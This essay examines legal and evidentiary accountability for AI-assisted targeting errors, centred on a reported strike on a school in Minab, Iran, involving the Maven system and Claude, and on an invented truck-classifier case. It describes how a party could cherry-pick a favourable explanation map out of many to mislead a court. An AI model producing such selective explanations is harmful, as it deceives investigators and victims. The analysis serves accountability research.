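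The Pentagon had fewer specialists in civilian harm, who might have checked other sources. Dnevni avaz's *Žurba, zastarjeli sistemi i srezan tim za zaštitu civila* (2026), a Bosnian newspaper article, lists cuts to the team for protecting civilians alongside haste and outdated systems. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, says that Bloomberg's investigation also named staffing cuts as a contributing cause. Neither source proves that a larger team would have examined this building. But a specialist would not have needed secret information to find the school, which had a website and years of online presence, and which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

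Three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into what The New Arab calls the Pentagon's "target-development platform". The sources said that officials bypassed them for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the strike. Dnevni avaz also reports that senior commanders knowingly bypassed warnings from key databases. If these accounts are right, the people in charge knew the old entry was a weakness and chose to accept it.

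### Did Maven recommend the school?

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, is the US military's main decision-support system for targeting. It combines satellite images, radar, drone video and other intelligence in one program. Albergotti says it can suggest targets, help rank them, and compare the fuel and munitions involved in different ways of attacking them. Planning that used to take hours or days now takes minutes. Maven also uses Claude, a language model from the company Anthropic, to scan and summarise documents.

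US forces used Maven heavily in the first days of the war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on it to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times was more cautious, writing that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

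None of this establishes that Maven had anything to do with the strike on the school, and the two main press reports on that question seem to contradict each other.

Albergotti's article, published in the news outlet Semafor on 18 March, blamed people. Its sources were former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. The former officials reasoned from their knowledge of how the military normally chooses fixed targets. They said that AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets, while analysts had chosen places like the Minab compound years earlier. This is good evidence about ordinary practice, but someone who had left the military could not know from it what Maven displayed on the eve of this war, and the inquiry had only just begun.

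Bloomberg's report appeared six months later and cited officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school site as a target. Калинин's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026), a Ukrainian article, also names Maven. Vedomosti's summary lists old intelligence, outdated satellite images and excessive trust in AI. Officials in the review were better placed than Albergotti's sources because they could have seen system records and heard from the people who took part. But nobody else can check the document they described, and an official may find it easier to blame software than a colleague. The articles about Bloomberg's findings all repeat one investigation, so they do not confirm each other.

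Erfan's headline, "Pentagon Blames AI", overstates even that investigation. Erfan reports that the officials listed people's overreliance on AI as one of four causes.

Both reports may be largely correct. "Recommended" could mean that Maven's image software analysed the compound and classified the building as military, or that Maven ranked an entry from the existing list highly. The second meaning fits better with what other outlets reported about the database, although that is an inference. If so, people made the original error, and the software repeated it in a recommendation that other people accepted.

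Albergotti's argument that AI would probably not have made this mistake is weaker if Bloomberg is right. Albergotti reasoned that software can take in far more information than people can, and that even an internet search would have turned up the school. But software can use information only if it has access to it and somebody has set it to look. A system that reads the official database but has no access to the analyst's note has less information about the building than the analyst had in 2019.

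Figures for Maven's accuracy don't help to answer the question. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad conditions, compared with 84% for human analysts. The figures are old and measure how well software recognises objects in images, which Maven did not have to do if the building was already on the list as a naval facility.

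David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. That is very likely true, since nobody has reported that Maven could launch a Tomahawk. But it doesn't show what the person saw on the screen, how long they spent on it, or whether they had reason to doubt it.

### What a screen could have shown

Outsiders don't know what the people who approved the strike saw. The examples below are invented, and the comments on them are inferences from the press reports.

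| Text on the screen | Would it have been correct? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "Recommended: naval facility in a Guard Corps compound; naval sites are a priority" | A faithful account of the reasoning, but false about the building | Makes the target look well supported |
| "Building type taken from database; newest image 2019" | Yes, if the reports about the imagery are right | Gives a reason to get a new image |
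| "Analyst's note, 2019: changes at this site" | Yes, but the software could not have found the note | Gives a reason to suspend the target |
| "Public listings show a school at this location" | Yes, but only software that checked public sources could show it | Gives a strong reason to suspend the target |

A good explanation technique would produce the first line, which is faithful and easy to read. A reviewer could check each part of it against the database and find that everything matched. Better explanations of the model would only have made the false entry more convincing. The same would be true of a heat map or a language model's summary if the error was already in the data.

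The second line gives only the source and age of the information (its provenance). A reviewer who sees "2019" can ask for a new image, just as one who sees an out-of-date position for the truck can ask for an update.

The Minab strike is also a reason not to expect too much from showing the age of data, which helps only if someone acts on it. If CNN's sources are right, the platform did show people that the intelligence was old, and they went ahead anyway. Commanders may not have wanted to take the time to check.

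The planners would probably have had time to check any target that carried a warning. Planners who have had a site on their list for years can order a satellite image, unlike an operator watching a truck approach a tunnel. If 300 of the first day's 1,000 targets had carried a warning and each check took an analyst 30 minutes, a team of 20 would have needed seven and a half hours. These numbers are guesses, and a check that needed a new satellite image could take much longer. But a team could probably finish most of the checks within the 24 to 48 hours that Albergotti's sources describe for a last review, and strikes on the targets still waiting for a check could be delayed.

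A platform could also enforce the check by refusing to pass a target on until someone had entered their name and the date of a new image, rather than showing a warning that anyone can dismiss. A commander could still override the refusal, but the platform would record the override, so investigators and reviewers would know who had accepted the old data and when.

People might treat this as paperwork. If most entries in the database are old, the platform will stop most targets, and a tired analyst will learn to glance at a picture and type in a date. Even a new image might not have been enough at Minab, because a school inside a former military compound may look much like a barracks from above unless the reviewer compares it with an older image or searches for the place online. Connecting the analyst's tool to the database would have been more reliable, because a person had already done the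 difficult part.

None of this would catch a recent error either. If planners did act on a report that a commander was at the site, the recent date beside it would have reassured them.

Investigators with access to the system could settle several of these points. The most important evidence would be the database entry as it stood on 28 February and the history of who had changed or confirmed it. They would also need Maven's recommendation, the alerts, the name of whoever dismissed them, and any summary Claude had written. They could then rerun the preserved version of Maven with only "naval facility" changed to "school". If the recommendation disappeared, the entry had caused it. If not, something else in the system had kept the building on the list.

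Officials would want to correct the database after the strike, but if the correction overwrote the only copy of the old entry, nobody could run that test.

### The US inquiry and the demands to publish it

An official quoted in an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer said that the US military had evidence "almost immediately" that the site of the school had been struck. In March, according to Reuters, military investigators preliminarily concluded that US forces were probably responsible. The New York Times reported on 11 March that the investigators had also examined whether AI models or other software were to blame.

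The Pentagon later raised the inquiry to a higher level. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* describes an independent investigation that began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. It also cites a CNN report that the military had delayed a separate review of the intelligence. Judging by the other press reports, the intelligence review matters most for understanding the error. Interviews with the people who planned and launched the strike could establish that they believed the target was a naval facility. Finding out why the database still listed it as one requires examining at least seven years of work by analysts, many of whom may never have heard of the strike plan.

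Members of Congress began asking questions within two weeks. Albergotti reports that more than 120 Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in March about the use of AI in the strikes and asked whether the Pentagon would investigate the attack as a possible war crime. In June, Trump said that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school and cited an investigation into the incident. Airwars notes that by then the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Guard Corps base.

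Trump's remark made it harder to justify keeping the inquiry secret, since the president was using its results in public. Lawmakers demanded on 13 July that the Pentagon release the findings, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). ARY News' *Probe of Iran school strike release demanded* (2026) reports that the Democratic senators among them, led by Kirsten Gillibrand, wanted the findings within a week. On 23 October, EconoTimes still described the inquiry as unpublished.

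Eight months is not unusually long for an inquiry of this kind. The NTSB took about 20 months to report on the Uber crash, which involved one car and a company that handed over its data. But the US government published its report on the Vincennes in the same year as the shootdown, including embarrassing details about what the crew had said and done. A complete report on Minab would probably contain US intelligence secrets, but the Pentagon could remove these and still say whether the alerts existed, whether anyone used the optional vetting procedure, and whether Maven recommended the site.

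The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command has tightened its targeting procedures and now uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. Some targeting experts had told the Los Angeles Times that automatic checks against public services such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for people to review. Such a check might well have found the school.

Only the inquiry can supply the facts needed to judge whether software that compares the entry with a public map would have saved anyone. Its warning would have added something important if the planners didn't know that the entry was doubtful, but they could have ignored it if they had already ignored several others in order to move faster. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the system, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify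 its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. More software will produce more alerts, and the military will still need people with the time and training to investigate them.

### What outsiders could learn about Maven in Somalia

US forces had been using Maven for more than eight years before the strike on Minab, and researchers outside the military have tried to find out what effect Maven had. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars with the news site The Intercept, examined its early use in Somalia. It was published on 18 November.

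The main obstacle is that the US classifies the number of its strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted. Shabibi therefore starts from December 2017, when the system reached Iraq, Syria and Somalia, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. In Somalia it went to Baledogle, an airbase that US special forces used. Airwars records civilian casualties from US strikes, so a researcher can compare the harm before and after Maven arrived, even without knowing which strikes it influenced.

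Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased with the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that AI reduced it. The second finding is better supported than any claim that Maven caused the increase. To see why, suppose that 20 strikes in a country kill 10 civilians before the software arrives, and 60 strikes kill 36 afterwards. Deaths per strike rise from 0.5 to 0.6. Suppose also that the software assisted half of the later strikes.

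| | 30 strikes with the software | 30 strikes without it | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the software made strikes safer | 15 deaths (0.5 per strike) | 21 deaths (0.7 per strike) | 36 |
| If the software made strikes more dangerous | 21 deaths (0.7 per strike) | 15 deaths (0.5 per strike) | 36 |

Outsiders see only the 36 deaths, which fit both rows equally well. A list of the strikes that used the software would rule out one row, but it wouldn't prove cause, because commanders might use the software for the most difficult targets.

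Other factors in Somalia could have affected the figures. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known US conflicts such as Iraq and Afghanistan. Looser conditions could have increased civilian deaths with or without AI, and could also have made the software more dangerous by giving people less reason to check its output.

The study is still useful for challenging the claim that AI makes strikes more precise. If the military has evidence that Maven reduced civilian deaths, it can publish the list of strikes that Maven assisted, or let researchers with security clearance compare them with other strikes.

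A strike in Syria shows how much can depend on a single disclosure. In 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the village of Barisha. Barakat, a farm worker, was travelling home nearby with two friends. Shabibi reports that Maven detected their vehicle, which the people watching had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm.

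The US military rejected Barakat's claim. It opened a second review after an investigation by the US broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book. For seven years, anyone investigating on Barakat's behalf could ask why the crew had fired, but had no reason to ask what the software had shown the commander, whether it had labelled the vehicle a threat or just a vehicle, or whether anyone had kept the record.

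## What the law needs from an explanation after a targeting error

A lawyer for Barakat would have to decide whom to accuse of what, and each accusation would need different evidence. The family of the driver in the invented truck case would have the same problem. They could claim that the state broke the law of war, that someone committed a war crime, that a commander failed to control subordinates, or that a soldier or the classifier's manufacturer was careless. If investigators replayed the classifier and found that the pipes caused the label "missile launcher", the family would have strong evidence against the manufacturer but almost none about what the operator intended.

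The law of war permits some attacks that kill civilians. An article in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, distinguishes harm that the attacker foresaw and the law permits, harm that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, and harm that someone could have foreseen and prevented. The family would need to show that someone could have foreseen and prevented the error.

### Four routes for the driver's family

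A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so the family could make a claim of state responsibility without finding a guilty individual, but they would have to show that the state breached one of its obligations. Their best argument is probably about precautions, because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Suppose the army's own tests had found that the classifier mislabeled 19 of 50 flatbeds at dusk, and the army fielded it without telling its operators. Replay could show that the truck's label was another error of the same kind. The test report would matter more, because it would show that the army knew about the problem before the strike.

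The army's lawyers could still argue that an army breaches the rule against attacking civilians only if it does so on purpose, not through carelessness. Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), report that this is debated. They also warn that when many people share the work of developing and using a weapon, it can be hard to establish when and where any of them breached an obligation. The family couldn't take the case to the International Court of Justice, because only states can be parties there.

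A war-crimes prosecutor would have to prove what the operator had in mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, but the operator thought the truck was a missile launcher. The ICC's general standard of knowledge is demanding, as Kwik and Van Engers (2021) point out in *Algorithmic fog of war*. The accused must have known that the violation "will occur in the ordinary course of events". An operator who had read about the 19 errors in 50 would have known of a serious risk, but knowing about a 38% error rate is very different from knowing that this target was civilian. Even a looser standard, *dolus eventualis*, would not cover an operator who had never heard about the errors, because it applies only to people who were aware of a risk and accepted it.

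A heat map can't supply the missing evidence of intent. Kwik and Van Engers describe a US case against a trader, Coscia, whose algorithm placed false orders to manipulate a market. The court found intent largely because of testimony that Coscia had asked for a program that would do this. If the programmers had only told the software to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, a conviction would have been doubtful. In the truck case, an email in which someone told the developer to label every flatbed as a launcher would be stronger evidence of intent than any analysis of the classifier.

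Without such an email, the developer is an unlikely defendant. Bo and colleagues explain that the Rome Statute covers people who assist a crime only if they acted "for the purpose of facilitating" it. A developer who forgot to include pipe trucks in the training data had no such purpose. The prosecutor would also have to connect work done in peacetime, perhaps years earlier, to the armed conflict.

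The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has used a very similar case to argue that autonomous weapons need not make accountability worse, because a soldier who attacks a vehicle genuinely believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime either. In *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo accepts that this gap exists but not that it is inevitable. Bo argues that the word "mistake" often hides failures spread across a system of people and software, in which everyone can blame someone else. Bo expects criminal law to turn towards failures of supervision and foreseeable risks. The danger is that courts will blame the nearest operator, as they have after some accidents with automated aircraft and cars. When Bo was writing, nobody had prosecuted a war crime involving an AI targeting system, so no court had tested either view.

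Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes by their subordinates. Under the Rome Statute, the prosecutor must show that a military commander had effective control over the troops, knew or should have known that they were committing or about to commit crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A case over the truck strike would probably fail, because an operator who made an honest mistake committed no crime, and a classifier is not a subordinate who can commit one. But if the commander received a report on the strike in the morning, left the launcher labels switched on, and a second driver died that night, the second death could support a case based on the commander's own decision. The evidence would be the time of the report, proof that the commander read it, and any order that followed.

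Commanders can also rely on checks that the state made earlier. In the Lieber Institute essay, William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force lawyer, writes that commanders may assume the systems issued to them are lawful, within any limits set by the weapons review or the instructions for use. Whether a commander has a defence could therefore depend on a single line in those instructions, such as "do not use against vehicles after sunset".

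Military discipline needs less proof because an army can punish a soldier for carelessness or for disobeying an order without showing that anyone committed a war crime. If the unit's rule was to check flatbeds with a second sensor, the investigator needs the rule, the training record and a log showing that the operator skipped the check, but doesn't need to know why the classifier chose its label. This makes discipline quick, but also likely to punish only the operator. Bo and colleagues recommend frequent administrative investigations, fact-finding inquiries that can deal with systemic faults as well as individual misconduct.

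Replay is most useful in a claim against the manufacturer. Under strict product liability, a claimant generally has to prove that a product was defective and caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. If an investigator edits out the pipes and the label changes to "truck" on replay, the family can show that the pipes produced the original label. They must also show that the operator would not have attacked without that label, which requires evidence about the operator.

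US law gives military contractors strong defences against claims over their equipment. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court protected contractors from claims over a design if the government had approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor had warned the government of any dangers that only the contractor knew about. If a system made errors at dusk, emails showing that the company knew could therefore matter more than an explanation of its neural network. Relatives of people killed on Iran Air Flight 655 sued both the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), an appeals court dismissed the claims because they arose from combat, so a better explanation of how Aegis worked would not have helped the relatives.

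| Route | What someone must prove | Model explanation | System log | Evidence about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | A breach of an obligation by someone acting for the state | Can help show that the error was foreseeable | Shows which checks took place | Test reports and instructions can show what the army knew |
| War crime | An unlawful attack, with intent or knowledge | Almost no help with intent | Shows what the accused saw and did | Essential |
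| Command responsibility | Subordinates' crimes, effective control, knowledge and failure to act | Almost no help | Shows when reports and warnings arrived | Essential |
| Discipline | Carelessness or a broken order | Rarely needed | Often enough, together with the unit's rules | Orders and training records |
| Claim against the manufacturer | A defect that caused the death | Strong, if others can repeat the test | Identifies the input and software version | Shows whether the label led to the attack |

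### What the operator could have known

The law judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them when they decided. A US tribunal at Nuremberg applied this rule in 1948 to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark because he expected Soviet troops to pursue his own. They didn't come. The tribunal thought he might have judged badly, but acquitted him on that charge because of how the situation had looked to him at the time. The UK made a declaration to similar effect when it ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains many of the rules on attacks. The declaration covers everyone who plans, decides on or carries out an attack, so it would apply to the operator too.

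The rule doesn't excuse people who avoid finding things out. Kwik and Van Engers write that the law tolerates reasonable mistakes made in good faith but expects attackers to take account of the available intelligence, the weapon's characteristics and any conditions that could make it less reliable. Dusk is one of those conditions.

Suppose investigators produce a heat map a month after the strike, and it shows that the pipes raised the launcher score. The operator never saw this map and could not have made one in 20 seconds, so it is weak evidence of whether the decision was reasonable. A saved copy of the screen is much better evidence. If the screen showed only the red box, the label and the 0.91, the operator has a fair defence. If it also showed "Not tested at dusk", and the unit had a rule about checking such targets again, the defence is much weaker, even though the classifier made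 the same error for the same reason.

Once an operator has acted on a real-time explanation, it becomes evidence, and it can be important even if it was false. If the screen displayed "raised launch rails" and a replay later shows that the classifier was responding to the truck's shadow, the displayed explanation still supports the operator's claim to have had a reason for believing the label. It also gives investigators a reason to question whoever designed or approved the display. If they had only the later, more accurate explanation, they might blame the operator for overlooking a problem that the screen had concealed.

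A forensic explanation can be weak evidence against one person but strong evidence against another. The operator could not have made a heat map before the truck reached the tunnel, but the developer could have made hundreds before the army bought the classifier. If those maps would have shown that the classifier confused pipes with rails, the developer and the officials who reviewed the system bear more responsibility than the operator. Investigators should therefore record when each person could have obtained each piece of information and how much work that would have taken.

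The rule also gives armies an incentive not to show operators a classifier's weaknesses, because operators who don't know about them are harder to blame. Kwik and Van Engers warn that opacity can shield both users and designers by keeping them ignorant. Manufacturers, however, are tempted to put a warning on every screen so that any error becomes the operator's fault. Courts can counter both incentives by asking what the army could reasonably have found out and displayed, and whether the operator had enough time to act on the warning. Who saw which warning, and when, would matter a great deal in the Minab case, where officials reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence.

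### Can anyone find out what went wrong?

Boothby thinks the most important difference between human and AI errors is that people can identify and understand a human mistake, forgive it and learn from it. With AI, it may be impossible to find out in time, or at all, what went wrong. Boothby also worries about systems that pass their tests by reaching right answers for wrong reasons. A classifier meant to detect launchers that had instead learned to look for long straight objects on flatbeds would pass any test that contained launchers and ordinary trucks but no trucks carrying pipes.

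In *I, Black Box*, Kovite (2019), a legal adviser at the American Red Cross and an Army reserve lawyer, doubts that people are so easy to understand. Kovite describes two experiments. In the first, people memorised pairs of words, and those who had learned "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent. They said they liked the box or that their mother used it, and never mentioned the words. In the second, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the researcher sometimes secretly gave them the photograph they had rejected. They noticed the switch only 25% of the time. Otherwise, they readily explained a choice they hadn't made.

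Soldiers make the same kinds of error under much greater pressure. In Afghanistan in 2011, US soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw what looked like armed men building a fighting position. They called in an air attack, but the people were girls cutting grass with sickles. Before the 2015 attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, a crew member on the aircraft asked whether people outside the building might be civilians. The person on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, "so those nine [personnel] are hostile". Kovite points out that this answer assumed the people were hostile when that was the question being asked.

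Kovite concludes that explainable AI might become easier to correct than human judgement. The experiments support Kovite's doubts about people much better than this hope for machines, because language models also leave out what determined their answers. Kunduz suggests the more modest lesson that records can correct memory. Anyone can spot the circular reasoning there because the exact words survive, whatever the speaker later remembered or believed. On the Vincennes, too, a recording corrected what sincere witnesses remembered. An investigator who asks the truck's operator a month later, "Why did you approve it?", may get an honest answer that is wrong, and should compare it with records of the screen and the radio traffic.

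Boothby's pessimism is also too general. Investigators at Tempe identified the software's errors in detail because engineers had written its rules and the car had kept a log. A neural network is harder to examine, but replaying the incident can at least show which changes to the image alter its output. One proposal from work on civil liability is that investigators use explanation techniques as forensic tools, alongside ordinary evidence such as recordings and damage. Logs would establish what happened, and tests on the model would help explain why. Manufacturers could use the same techniques before selling a system and keep the results to prove they had looked for foreseeable faults. These tests might clear a defendant or point to someone the claimant hadn't thought of suing.

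Bo and colleagues focus more on the people around the model. They want states to set out in advance who is responsible for each decision in developing and using an autonomous weapon, so that investigators can tell who should have known about a problem. They suggest that the legal review of a weapon should assess how opaque it is, and conclude that a weapon that prevented a state from tracing conduct would probably be incompatible with the law and that states should not deploy it.

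Some governments think autonomous weapons could make tracing easier. The UK told the UN talks in 2018 that anyone who fields such a weapon should leave an "auditable trail" showing who made the decisions and how they assessed its suitability, and that automatic recording might even improve accountability. The United States made a similar argument about investigations in 2019. Both arguments are plausible for the truck, since a computer can record the time of every label and click more exactly than a person can remember it. But the recordings will help only if the governments keep them and let investigators use them.

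### Explanations from people with something to lose

After a strike, the army or the manufacturer usually controls the model and pays the people who explain it. Bordt and colleagues argued in 2022 that explanations produced after a decision do not provide the transparency the law is meant to ensure when the party giving them has an interest in the result. There is rarely one correct explanation of a neural network's output, so an interested party can choose a favorable one without falsifying any data.

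In the truck case, the manufacturer might want to blame an unusual shadow instead of a general weakness with pipes. Its expert could try three kinds of heat map, with four settings and five random seeds for each, which gives 60 maps. Suppose that only one map in 20 happens to highlight the shadow. If the maps were independent, the chance of finding at least one that did would be

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 0.95$$

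The expert could show that map in court and truthfully say that a standard method had produced it. Real maps are not independent, so the exact figure means little, but an expert would still be tempted to show only that map. The judge would also need to know about the other 59.

This is a serious problem for a legal duty of explicability. Article 36 notes that civilian law already treats explanation both as a requirement for systems and as part of the response to people harmed by automated processing. Extending this to weapons would give the driver's family an explanation, which current military practice rarely offers. But if the duty required only "an explanation", the manufacturer could hand over whichever map suited it best. A duty to preserve the model and its inputs, and to let someone else test them, would make it much harder for the manufacturer to comply with a misleading explanation.

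Logs are harder to tailor to an inquiry, because the system writes them before anyone knows there will be one, but the army still decides which logs to keep and which to release. Human witnesses also have a stake in the outcome. Kovite cites evidence that people tend to explain their decisions in ways that make them look good, and an operator facing a disciplinary hearing has more reason than most to do so. A manufacturer that had failed to preserve the model could use Boothby's point about errors that nobody can identify as a convenient defence.

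Courts can test evidence from interested parties. Wells (2025), in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare*, describes a Ukrainian case that began in June 2022, when a military drone filmed Russian forces firing on a civilian couple's car near Izium. Soldiers then threw the wounded husband into a ditch. Police later collected shell casings and found intercepted calls in which a Russian soldier told his wife and a friend that he had killed a man. Information from a prisoner helped identify the speaker as Klim Kerzhaev, a company commander. A court convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

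Ukraine had an obvious interest in that result, and its authorities gathered most of the evidence. But the video, the calls and the casings supported one another, and a forger would have had to make them all match. Nobody needed to explain an algorithm to reach that result. For the truck, the nearest equivalent would be to compare the classifier's log with the raw video, the radio traffic and the wreckage.

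Wells discusses using a separate expert for each system involved when a case does depend on an algorithm. One witness could explain the drone's camera, another the classifier, and a third the software that ranked the targets. The other side could then question each step, but no one has tried this yet. Wells also warns that judges may reject unfamiliar evidence too readily or, through automation bias, trust it too much.

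A court could limit the manufacturer's freedom to choose by having both sides agree on the tests before anyone runs them. An independent body would hold the model, and experts for both sides would have to use the same copy and report every result. Replay suits this arrangement because the opposing expert can repeat a run and see whether the label changes. These rules would make a selective explanation of a neural network much easier to expose, although the explanation would still be incomplete.

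### What current rules require

Existing military policies rarely require this much. Four of the main ones are US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, the US-led Political Declaration on military AI, and JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's rules on dependable AI. The table gives the January 2023 version of the US directive.

| Policy | Force | Explanation | Audit and records |
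|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binding inside the Pentagon | Displays that trained operators can readily understand; technology that "relevant personnel" can explain | Technology and data sources that relevant personnel can audit |
| NATO principles (2021) | Political commitment | Applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Review and validation by NATO or its members |
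| Political Declaration (2023) | Political commitment | Training so that users understand what a system can and can't do | Methods, data and documents that a state's own defence personnel can audit |
| JSP 936 (2024) | Binding inside the UK Ministry of Defence | Outputs that relevant people can appropriately understand, with the means built into the design | Ethical risk assessments, and senior officers responsible for AI |

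These policies are mainly about building and using systems well, so they would help the operator in the truck case more than the driver's family. None gives a victim or an outside investigator a right to see the records. Words such as "relevant" and "appropriately" also give the armed forces wide discretion. An army might satisfy all four policies by letting its own engineers inspect the classifier and giving its operators a clear display, yet keep no record of what a particular operator saw on a particular evening.

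The US directive is also limited because it governs weapons and probably doesn't cover software that only recommends targets to people. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means and calls for an update to the Pentagon's definitions. Separating autonomous weapons from decision-support systems makes little sense for an investigator. As Bo notes, the two work in similar ways up to the use of force, and an army could turn a decision-support system into an autonomous weapon by removing the person who approves the attack.

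The UN talks on autonomous weapons have the same difficulty with scope. The participating states have long agreed that accountability can't pass from people to machines, and some have asked for procedures for reporting incidents. The talks began in 2013, and a group of government experts has led them since 2017. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block a text. States still disagree about whether any new rules should be legally binding.

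The experts could help investigators a lot without settling the harder question of which weapons to ban. They could require states to keep the model, its inputs and the operator's display for a fixed time after every attack, and to investigate credible reports of civilian harm. Even a binding text along these lines might not cover the attack on the truck, since a person approved it, but it would cover the same classifier in a drone that chose its own target.

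### Who can obtain the records

The army's own investigators have the best access, although they may need the manufacturer's help with the model and its training data. An army can avoid some disputes if the purchase contract requires the manufacturer to keep every version it has delivered and hand it over after an incident.

Police and prosecutors often have to ask the military for its records. Wells explains that armed forces classify almost everything they collect in operations, usually have no legal obligation to share it with law enforcement, and can lawfully refuse on grounds of national security. AI may make them more cautious, because if nobody can tell which data would help an enemy's AI system, officials have a reason to protect all of it. They may also doubt whether the recipient can keep the data secure, particularly after hackers broke into the ICC's systems in 2023. NATO has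 policies for sharing biometric data with law enforcement but no equivalent for drone footage.

Defendants have a stronger claim to see the evidence than most outsiders. The right to a fair hearing generally includes access to the prosecution's evidence and to anything the prosecution holds that could help the defence. If the truck's operator were on trial, the most helpful document might be the test report that nobody had passed on. The prosecutor would have to get it from the army before disclosing it. In civil-law countries, prosecutors usually must look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt. Courts can hear secret evidence in closed sessions or let witnesses testify anonymously, which protects military methods but makes the evidence harder for the defence to challenge.

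International investigators mostly depend on the state's goodwill. Bo and colleagues identify one exception, for investigators acting under a binding decision of the UN Security Council. The United States, Russia, China, France and the UK can each veto such a decision, so this exception is unlikely to help in a case against any of them. The UN mission that investigated Minab had to work without the US military's records.

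The driver's family would normally come last. They could bring a civil claim and ask the court to order disclosure, but the government could again cite national security. If an ally's drone had filmed the truck, even a government that wanted to show the family the video would have to ask the ally first, because the usual rule for shared intelligence is that a state doesn't pass on another state's information without permission.
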